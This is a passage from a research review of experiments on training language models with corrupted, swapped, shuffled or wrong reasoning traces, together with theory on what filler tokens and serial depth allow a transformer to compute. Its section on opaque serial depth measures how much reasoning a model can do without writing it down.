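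This shows that the model writes shortened solutions only if it was trained on them. Writing a minimal solution may still require planning, because the test problems are new and a model that has learned to leave out unneeded quantities still has to identify them in each problem.

Another model was trained on a mixture of 90 percent full and 10 percent minimal traces. If it had reproduced that mixture, about 44 percent of its traces at 15 operations would have been minimal, including those for problems with nothing to omit, but 73.9 percent were. This may be because the researchers always took the model's most probable next token. Needed quantities appear in every training trace and unneeded ones don't, so the most probable token may more often lead to a needed quantity.

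The second objection is that the training questions always ask for the last quantity in a chain of calculations, such as the organs in a salt marsh. A model that always works towards the end of that chain will appear to select the quantities needed for the answer. There was also little to leave out, since half the standard problems with 20 operations had no unneeded quantities.

Puduppully and colleagues tested this in two ways, using the model trained on correct, minimal traces. First, they widened the problems by adding more unneeded sentences while keeping the original question. A typical widened problem had between 6 and 11 unneeded sentences, about a third of which defined quantities that depended on the chain. Second, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. Ye and colleagues had also used this kind of question. The table shows results for problems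 generated with 20 operations.

| Problems | Question | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers whose trace has unneeded quantities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 84.5 | 0.4 |
| Widened | Original | 67.6 | 1.3 |
| Standard | Re-asked | 86.9 | 3.7 |
| Widened | Re-asked | 76.3 | 9.6 |

Traces stayed minimal when the researchers added distractors but kept the original question, and were minimal less often when the question changed. In the second case, 89 to 97 percent of the unneeded quantities the model computed were on the original chain, although only 18 to 28 percent of the unneeded quantities it could have computed were on that chain. For example, when asked how many salivary glands a manatee has, the model tends to also compute the organs per manatee and per marsh, but almost never the walruses.

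Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality depends on how the questions are posed, and that the standard test can't distinguish it from planning. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is too strong, because more than 90 percent of the correctly answered re-asked problems still had minimal traces. A model that always followed the original chain, whatever the new question, would have added unneeded quantities to nearly all of them. These models mostly respond to the question they are given, with a bias towards the chain that would have been likely in training.

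The two groups measured much the same thing. At 20 operations, Ye and colleagues found an average of 0.12 unneeded quantities per re-asked solution, and Puduppully and colleagues found 0.18. Ye and colleagues attributed theirs to planning errors, since their probe also tended to classify these quantities as needed. At 15 operations, it did so for 227 of the 332 that appeared in the model's solutions.

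Both explanations could be true. In the training problems, a quantity is needed exactly when it lies on the chain, so the network may have learned to track the chain and use it to determine which quantities it needs. Ye and colleagues trained their probe on the same kind of problem, so the probe's training didn't separate the two either. Puduppully and colleagues tested only the written traces. Their results don't contradict the probe results, but the probe may have detected whether a quantity is on the chain rather than whether it is needed. Training the probe on re-asked questions would better test whether the network represents what the current question needs.

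### Swapped traces and no traces

As in the mazes, the model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one. Its accuracy depended heavily on the length of the problem:

| Operations | Correct traces (%) | No traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 66.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 36.6 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
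| 15 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 18.0 | 16.5 |

The overall score of 81.7 percent is high because nearly half the problems in that test need four operations or fewer, and all three models can solve those. The solution-only model's lead over the swapped model peaks at 21.6 points, on problems with ten operations. By 20 operations, both score close to the 15 percent a model could get by always answering 0.

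The overall gap between the two is only 5.9 points, but it is probably real. Puduppully and colleagues trained four models on swapped traces, two with random swaps and two with traces matched to the problem's number of operations. All four scored between 79.9 and 81.7 percent. A second solution-only run would make the comparison more reliable.

Two published outputs suggest what the swapped traces may look like. One problem is about a shark's bones and the other about the animals in a newt enclosure, but in both the model writes three almost identical sentences about canned peas and canned broth, with every value equal to 0, and then gives the right answer. When the trace has no connection to the problem, always choosing the most probable token will tend to produce the same text each time. If these outputs are typical, the model writes a short, nearly fixed preamble, which gives it few extra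 passes through the network.

With matched traces, longer problems should get longer traces, which would give the model more forward passes on the problems that require them. But this model did no better, so if its traces did vary in length, the extra passes helped little.

That may explain why swapped traces don't help, but not why they do harm. Training on them may use up some of the network's capacity on text it can't predict from the problem. Or the solution-only model may have trained on more problems in the same number of steps. Ye and colleagues fill each training sequence by placing problems end to end, so leaving out the traces makes room for more, and Puduppully and colleagues may have done the same.

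### Shuffled traces

Swapping removes everything in the trace that relates to the problem. Puduppully and colleagues also tried a milder change that keeps the right words and numbers but makes some or all of the trace unreadable. They shuffled all the tokens in the first 10, 30, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the sentences in each training trace and left the rest intact. Because the software never shuffled only part of a sentence, the 10 percent setting affected 21 percent of the tokens on average.

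| Training traces | Up to 15 operations (%) | 15 operations (%) | 20 operations (%) | 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10 percent shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30 percent shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50 percent shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 75 percent shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 percent shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
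| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

None of the shuffled models wrote a trace that passed the check, because each trace began with a scrambled block. The model with 10 percent shuffled still matched the one trained on correct traces at every length. The match is less surprising given that light shuffling mostly affects steps that need little or no calculation. The first sentence of a valid trace has to define a quantity that depends on no other, such as the 18 ilea.

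With 30 percent shuffled, the model solved 74.9 percent of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the solution-only model. A second run reached 69.4 percent.

The scrambled blocks appear to contain usable results. In one published output, two of the readable sentences each take a value from the block, 13 and 22. Both values and the final answer are correct. In another, the correct value is 19, but the model takes 5, which belongs to a different quantity. The answer is wrong even though every later calculation is right. Two examples can't prove that the block causes the answer, but they are what we would expect if the model uses it to store intermediate results. The trace is invalid because the checking program can't read it, but it still carries information about the problem.

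Models trained on heavily shuffled traces did worse than models trained without traces. On problems longer than those in training, models trained with at least 75 percent shuffling usually failed to stop writing, so their scores were near zero partly because they never gave an answer.

### Why the mazes may have come out differently

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the number of consecutive steps explains the contrast with the mazes. Longer word problems need more calculations in sequence, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of them without generating intermediate steps. The unfamiliar mazes had different layouts but the same 30 by 30 grid. The steep fall in accuracy without useful traces fits this explanation.

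This doesn't explain why swapped traces helped on familiar mazes, which can also have long routes. The form of the answer may matter. A maze plan lists many cells, and the model gets another pass through the network for each one, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number. On mazes that needed longer searches, Valmeekam and colleagues tested only a model trained on correct traces. Testing a model trained on swapped traces on the same mazes would show whether its accuracy also collapses as the chain grows.

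The strength of the solution-only model is another likely cause, and the maze results offer some evidence for it. The small solution-only model did badly on Wilson mazes, but when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers alone, it solved 99.7 percent of them. Fine-tuning on swapped traces gave 98.0 percent. On drunkard's-walk mazes, the model scored 61.5 percent with answers alone and 38.1 percent with swapped traces. Once the solution-only model was strong, swapped traces did not help on these mazes and sometimes hurt performance, as in the word problems.

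The amount of training data may partly explain the difference in baselines. The word-problem models trained on more than 50 million newly generated sequences, while the small maze models made about four passes through 500,000 mazes.

A swapped maze trace still gives the model practice with coordinates and neighbouring cells, which helps with every other maze. A trace about canned broth, swapped into a problem about sharks, gives practice in arithmetic but names quantities that don't exist in that problem. Maze traces are also much longer, often thousands of tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues' recipe limits a whole problem and its solution to 768 tokens.

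These explanations are inferences, because the two sets of experiments differ in all these ways at once. Training the word-problem models on much less data would help separate the explanations, because it would weaken the solution-only model. If swapped traces then helped, the strength of that baseline would explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. If they still did harm, the length of the chain or the content of the traces would be a more likely cause.

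## Fine-tuning language models on wrong or altered traces

The word-problem models and most of the maze models started from random parameters, so all their abilities came from the experimenters' data. A pretrained language model already has some skill at arithmetic and reading, and perhaps at mazes. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If this mainly brings out abilities the model already has, faults in the traces might do less harm.

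### Swapped maze traces in a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the model's plan accuracy, as a percentage, after training on Wilson mazes.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
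| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers stress that training on wrong traces can greatly raise accuracy over the original model. But training on answers alone helped as much or more on every kind of maze except the last, where the model trained on wrong traces solved five more mazes per thousand. On DFS mazes, correct traces raised accuracy 21 points above training on answers alone, while swapped traces added nothing. On drunkard's-walk mazes, where the model's searches usually went wrong, even correct traces lowered accuracy.

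Unlike the small models trained from scratch, Qwen3-8B learned Wilson mazes so well from answers alone that swapped traces could improve its results only slightly. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it may have trained on mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format. It could already solve 14.5 percent of drunkard's-walk mazes before any fine-tuning.

### Solutions that end in the wrong answer

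When developers train a small language model on a stronger model's solutions, they usually discard those with wrong final answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained models on the wrong solutions too. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. The right answer came at the end of 22,222 solutions, and a wrong one at the end of 25,778. They fine-tuned separate copies of several models on the two sets. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

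| Model | No fine-tuning (%) | Correct solutions (%) | Wrong solutions (%) | Share of the gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79 |

Across these models and two training objectives, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7 percent of the gain from training on correct ones. The models didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. On problems from its training set, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1 to 34.6 percent after training on wrong solutions, and to 36.4 percent after training on correct ones.

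Many of the wrong solutions are nearly right. In one problem, the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004 cancels to 2008/4 = 502. A wrong solution rewrites each fraction as (k + 1)/k and cancels the terms correctly, but it starts at k = 2 instead of k = 1 and gets 503/2. A model that imitates this solution learns a sound method along with an error specific to one problem. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies mainly to local errors like this one.

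The subject of the solutions also seems to matter little in Yu and colleagues' tests. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions, its mathematics average rose to 44.6 percent with correct solutions and 43.7 percent with wrong ones. Both scores are slightly above the 42.8 percent it reached after training on correct mathematics solutions. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on only 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and it improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to organise what it knows into steps. If solutions from another subject teach this equally well, we shouldn't expect a few errors in the mathematics to matter much.

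The 94.7 percent is a share of the gain over a model with no fine-tuning, because the study has no model trained on answers alone. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In the Qwen3-8B experiment on DFS mazes, swapped traces kept 77 percent of the gain over the original model, but none of the gain over the model trained on answers alone.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a task where training on wrong solutions worked much worse. They fine-tuned smaller models on solutions sampled from Gemma-2-27B. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B as percentages.

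| Test | Human-written solutions | Model's correct solutions | Model's wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| Countdown | None available | 36 | 16 |

On Countdown, fine-tuning on correct solutions gave about twice the accuracy of fine-tuning on wrong ones, and the ratio was nearly the same for the two other models tested. The researchers discarded wrong solutions that broke the rules of the game, so each remaining one is a legal series of operations that misses the target. The hard part of Countdown is choosing operations that hit the target, and none of the wrong solutions contains an example of that.

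The small lead for wrong solutions on GSM8K may be due to chance. It is about 26 of 1,319 test problems, after training on only 594 solutions. The training problems also differed, because wrong solutions could come only from problems that Gemma-2-27B sometimes failed. Those problems were probably harder than the ones in the correct set, whose solutions the researchers picked at random.

Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why training on wrong solutions can work better than training on human ones. The first is that a language model learns more easily from another model's writing. Training on human MATH solutions paraphrased by Gemma-2-27B, instead of the originals, raised accuracy from 17 to 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

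The second is that a wrong answer doesn't reliably indicate bad steps. The researchers read ten correct and ten wrong solutions from Gemma-2-27B. Six of the wrong ones had only minor faults, while four of the correct ones were fundamentally flawed. One problem asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from six courses if English and at least one of two mathematics courses must be included. A solution in the "correct" set reaches the right answer, 9, by wrongly dividing the choices into three overlapping cases and counting three programmes in each.

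To find out how much error a model can tolerate, they asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions that were flawed throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on different mixtures of these and correct solutions. Accuracy on MATH was 23 percent with no flawed solutions, 18 percent when a quarter were flawed, 14 percent at half, 12 percent at three quarters, and 8 percent when all were flawed. The model had scored 12 percent without any fine-tuning or worked examples.

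The ordinary wrong solutions and the fully flawed ones came from the same model, ended in wrong answers, and were about equally predictable to Gemma-2-2B at the start of training. Yet training on the ordinary wrong solutions led to 19 percent accuracy, and training on the flawed ones led to 8 percent. The sound steps in the ordinary solutions probably explain the difference, so a familiar style does not make up for flawed reasoning in the training data.

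Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hint Tuning* that adding wrong-answer traces improved results, but the evidence is weak. Their method trains reasoning models to write shorter traces. When trained on all 1,000 traces, the model scored 50.0 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 53.3 percent on HMMT, another competition. When trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3 and 33.3 percent.

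The full set was more than twice as large and contained more of the long traces on difficult problems, so correctness wasn't the only difference. Much of the 20-point gap could also be due to chance, because each test has just 30 problems and every score is consistent with a single attempt per problem. In the main experiments, with 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model scored only 32.7 percent on HMMT.

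A solution with a wrong answer usually still uses the problem's numbers and follows a workable method up to the first error, whereas a swapped trace does neither. The good results with wrong solutions are therefore evidence that models can learn from traces with errors, but they have little bearing on whether models can learn from irrelevant traces.

### Corrupted digits and displaced steps

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of damage on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The training data were 4,618 correct responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, each with a long exploratory trace followed by a written-up solution. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

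| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Points below intact traces |
|---|---|---|
| Intact traces | 66.3 | |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 2.1 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 3.2 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 | 3.3 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 4.3 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 | 10.2 |
| No fine-tuning | 54.2 | 12.1 |
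| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | 21.8 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | 63.6 |

(The paper prints 56.7 percent for the model without fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's overall structure matters far more than the content of its steps. The best evidence is that shuffling the steps, which changes only their order, removed most of the gain from fine-tuning. The model trained on shuffled traces began over 92 percent of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

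The other half of the conclusion holds only for small pieces of content. Putting the steps in random order lowers the score by 10.2 points. Using steps from other problems also destroys the order, but lowers the score by 21.8 points. The extra 11.6 points are roughly the effect of making the steps irrelevant, since each inserted step was sound in itself and came from a correct solution to a different problem.

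Simple probability also helps explain why the model tolerates wrong digits. When 70 percent of digits are replaced at random, each position still has a 37 percent chance of holding the right digit, because a random digit is right one time in ten. Any particular wrong digit has only a 7 percent chance of appearing there. Over thousands of examples, a model can learn the right digit. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model can't learn which is right. It then probably writes random numbers in its answers too, which would explain the collapse to 2.7 percent.

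When Li and colleagues changed whole steps, they left the written-up solution intact. The model trained with all steps deleted is therefore a baseline without traces, although its training data still included a short explanation. It scored 5.0 points higher than the model trained on steps from other problems. In the word-problem experiments, models trained on swapped traces also did worse than models trained on answers alone.

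Small differences in the table mean little, because two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems. Removing a fifth of words such as "wait" led to 62.3 percent accuracy, while removing half of them led to 65.9 percent. The milder change has no obvious reason to do more harm, so gaps of three or four points could be noise. Most of the changes to content had effects no larger than that, but changes to order or relevance had larger ones.

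### Wrong evidence in question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) pairs wrong traces with right answers, as in the maze swap, but for questions about short texts. One question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed by Haigazian University in 1965–66. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace names the type of question ("during") and quotes the sentence about the museum. A wrong trace names another type and quotes an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a job in 1959.

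They fine-tuned two small language models on three collections of questions. CoTemp contains questions like the one above about overlapping dates, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reading exercises. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
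| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Models trained on wrong traces did better than models trained on correct ones in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. Wrong traces did best on CoTemp, but a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better there with correct traces. It answered 82.0 percent of questions correctly after training on correct traces and 79.3 percent after training on wrong ones.

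Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably lead to correct answers. But in most of these comparisons, correct traces didn't help. Only Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO gained much from them, and its score with answers alone is suspiciously low, since the smaller Llama model scored 33.4 percent on the same questions. Where correct traces bring no benefit, the experiment can't show whether wrong traces would remove one. These questions may be too short to need a trace, since a model has little left to work out once it finds the right sentence.

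On MARCO, the models trained on wrong evidence surprisingly cited the right evidence more often than those trained on correct evidence (52.5 vs. 40.6 percent for Qwen, and 43.9 vs. 21.4 percent for Llama). Either the "wrong" evidence was often relevant, or the scoring was lenient. The researchers also found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers, but they tested only models trained on wrong traces, and that training gave the models no reason to rely on their traces.

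### Readable traces and coherent traces

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for CoTemp questions. Each group of 25 saw one of four types: traces by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, or the short correct traces built from a template. Participants rated how predictable, clear and complete the traces were, giving the R1 traces between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5 and the template traces between 4.6 and 4.9. They rated the mental effort of reading the R1 traces at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the template traces.

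Training on these types of trace gave nearly the opposite ranking. R1 traces led to the highest accuracy in all but one of the models, and template traces to the lowest. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) concludes that the most useful traces need not have "semantic structure". The ratings don't establish this, because people can find a long, repetitive trace tiring even when it is about the right question and mostly correct. The R1 traces used for training all led to the right answer, and they were much longer than the two-sentence template. The study is good evidence that developers shouldn't choose training traces by how pleasant they are to read, but it didn't test whether the traces' content mattered.

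A trace can also read well and still be wrong. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) examines this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that the researchers trained on GSM8K with outcome-based reinforcement learning. No program can fully check solutions written in ordinary language, so they used language models to check individual steps for logical errors. They call a trace coherent if it has no such errors. Every valid trace is coherent, but a trace that misreads the problem and then reasons correctly from that misreading is coherent without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues found many such traces in their word problems.

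Reinforcement learning made the traces more coherent, especially on problems the model solved only after the training, but the study warns against treating this as an improvement in validity. In the maze experiments, the same kind of reward raised validity in some models and lowered it in others, depending on how often a model could reach the right answer after a faulty trace. In short word problems, an error in the steps usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers may favour coherent steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) points out that the GSM8K study rewarded only final answers, which leaves open whether rewarding correct steps would do more.

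### Which damage costs most

The table orders the main kinds of damage roughly by how many points they lowered accuracy compared with intact or correct traces. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, so the order is most reliable among the rows from Li and colleagues, who used one model and one set of tests.

| Damage | Experiment | Points lost | Compared with training without traces |
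|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer, most steps sound | Yu and colleagues, mathematics | Between a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 2.5 | Not tested |
| Half the digits wrong | Li and colleagues | 2.1 | 14.7 points better |
| Wrong final answer, most steps sound | Li and colleagues | 3.2 | 13.6 points better |
| Right steps in random order | Li and colleagues | 10.2 | 6.6 points better |
| Flawed throughout, wrong answer | Chandra and colleagues, MATH | 15 | Not tested |
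| Legal moves that miss the target | Chandra and colleagues, Countdown | 16 to 20 | Not tested |
| Steps from other problems | Li and colleagues | 21.8 | 5.0 points worse |
| Whole trace from another maze | Valmeekam and colleagues, Qwen3-8B on DFS mazes | 22.7 | 1.6 points worse |

Local mistakes in the training traces reduce performance only slightly. Performance falls further when the steps are out of order, and further still when the trace is unrelated to the problem. Countdown is an exception among the wrong-answer results, probably because missing the target means the whole search failed, not just its last step.

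Of the kinds of damage in the table, only irrelevant material is known to leave a model worse off than training without traces. The small maze models trained from scratch are the main counterexample. Li and colleagues' result is consistent with the explanation that irrelevant traces help only when training on answers alone teaches a model little.

The wrong-answer results are the hardest to interpret, because Yu and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues trained no models on answers alone. Doing so with the same problems would take little compute, since the training sequences would be much shorter. If answers alone produced most of the gain in mathematics, the 94.7 percent figure would be weak evidence about traces of any kind. If they produced almost none, it would be strong evidence that a model can learn nearly as much from a trace that is wrong in places as from a correct one.

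## What extra tokens can compute when their content is irrelevant

Traces from the wrong maze greatly helped the small Wilson model, but traces from the wrong word problem hurt performance. If irrelevant tokens help when a model answers, the help must come from the extra passes through the network, which can perform only certain kinds of computation.

### Serial and parallel steps

A transformer sends every token through the same stack of layers. At each position, a layer combines the layer below's outputs from that position and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward along the text, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. Each layer does a small, fixed amount of sequential work, so a single pass can't complete a long calculation in which each step depends on the last.

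Writing a token avoids this limit. The top layer's output determines the next token, which then enters the bottom layer at the next position. With L layers and t written tokens, the longest chain of dependent layers grows from L to roughly t × L. But with the maze models' vocabulary of 944 tokens, each token can carry at most ten bits from the top layer back to the bottom.

If every token is a dot regardless of what the network has computed, the tokens carry no results back to the first layer. The network can still do calculations at each dot's position, and later positions can use the results, but every path from question to answer goes through the layers only once. Filler tokens therefore let the network do more calculations in parallel, but don't increase how many it can do in sequence.

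### What theorists have proved

Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input, provided the number of gates grows only polynomially. The gates are "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results for transformers that answer immediately:

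problems solvable without written steps ⊆ TC⁰

This assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores numbers with about log n bits for an input of length n, which is just enough precision to count positions.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed transformers that write t(n) tokens before answering:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

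TIME(t) contains the problems a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) contains those a transformer can solve by writing t tokens. The left half means a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. The network needs this record to find the symbol under the machine's head, which it does by adding up the past movements and looking for the last time the head was in the same place.

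A logarithmic number of extra tokens adds little power, while a polynomial number lets transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The proof that transformers can solve all of these problems requires an idealised form of attention, a slightly unusual mask and a modified normalisation step, but the proof that they can solve no others doesn't.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that even slightly more written tokens make more problems solvable. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems solvable with r(n) steps. For reasonable step counts r(n) of at least n, and any ε above zero, CoT(r(n)) is strictly smaller than CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)). For example, some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 written tokens but not with about n.

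Filler doesn't extend a transformer's power in this way. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that adding a polynomial number of dots only makes the input polynomially longer. A circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can still do the whole computation, so the problem stays in TC⁰. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with enough padding solve exactly the problems in a standard version of TC⁰. Filler can therefore help only with problems inside the class.

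These limits assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved this, although most theorists believe it. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they rule out nothing for a maze that is always 30 by 30. And they apply to the best possible parameters, not the parameters that training finds.

### Dots in place of a trace

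Pfau and colleagues looked for a problem that was too hard for a small transformer to answer immediately but easy to split into parallel parts. In their 3SUM task, the model receives a list of short digit sequences and must classify whether any three add up to zero, ignoring carries. In the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13, the sequences B, C and D qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero.

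A transformer could use the dots to test many pairs of items in parallel. One layer would add a different pair at each dot's position, so that one position holds C + D = 35. The next layer would check at every position whether some third item cancels the sum, as B does here. The answer position would then read all the results at once.

The researchers trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. With 12 items, it answered correctly 66 percent of the time without filler, which they describe as near random, and 100 percent with filler. With six items, it could learn the task with or without filler.

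However, the model needed training in which half the examples had dots and the other half had the pair sums written out. Training with dots alone left accuracy on 14 items at about 71 percent, no better than without filler. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach the model to use dots either.

This complicates the explanation that swapped maze traces help by providing extra computation, because the swapped maze model had no such training. Either mazes are easier to learn to solve in parallel, perhaps because each training plan gives feedback on many moves instead of one yes-or-no answer, or much of the gain came from practice with coordinates and neighbouring cells.

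Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained models with a dedicated "pause" token. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), using pauses throughout pretraining improved results on a range of tests, while introducing them only in fine-tuning gave mixed results.

Brauer and colleagues found that two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from filler without any such training. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and showed the models five examples in the same format. The table gives the best results reported for each task, along with those of Pfau and colleagues. In Pfau and colleagues' second task, 2SUM-Transform, the input is scrambled by a rule that appears only at the end, and the model must undo the scrambling and count the pairs that add to zero.

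| Model | Task | No filler (%) | Filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34-million-parameter model | 3SUM, 12 items | 66 | 100 |
| 34-million-parameter model | 2SUM-Transform | 78.7 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | One recalled fact plus a given number | 54 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Sum of two recalled facts | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chain of simple equations | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Sum of two recalled facts | 27.3 | 35.6 |
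| Kimi K2 | Chain of simple equations | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. That is what the architecture predicts, because positions before the question can't read it.

The researchers also decoded the hidden values at the dots' positions. When a model added two facts, the first number appeared at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. In the equation task, intermediate results appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each result instead appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the view that filler spreads a single pass over more positions.

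### How much serial work can go unwritten

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count once, so adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps. For a transformer with L layers of width D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to

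L × (log T + log D)

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model from Google, one estimate puts the upper bound on serial depth at 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens. Padding a prompt from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens with dots would add a great deal of workspace but raise this bound by only about 100 operations, or less than 1 percent.

The depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts DiffusionGemma's depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the information passed between rounds counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

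Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before training to decide which written tokens count as readable. Tokens qualify if the model first learned them from human-understandable material and nobody has since repurposed them to encode something else, even if later training makes the text garbled. Under this rule, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly. The measure gives an upper bound on the serial work between tokens, but it can't show whether those tokens are informative to a reader.

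### A maze solved in a few parallel rounds

If a trace is independent of the maze, its tokens can't hold intermediate results about the maze. The model has to find the first move of the plan within the sequential depth of one pass through its layers, using the trace's positions only for extra computation. Later moves get further passes, but by then the model may already have written a wrong move.

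A small loop-free maze shows how this could work. The start S leads to a fork A. From A, one passage goes to a dead end B and another to a second fork C. From C, one passage goes to a dead end D and another to the goal G.

Someone walking with one hand on the wall would go S, A, B, A, C, D, C, G. They would enter and leave both dead ends, but go through each passage on the route only once. A parallel method can use this fact by determining, for each passage and each direction, whether a walker who continues with a hand on the wall would reach the goal or the start first.

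| Passage | Walking away from S, reaches first | Walking back towards S, reaches first | On the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A | Goal | Start | Yes |
| A–B | Goal | Goal | No |
| A–C | Goal | Start | Yes |
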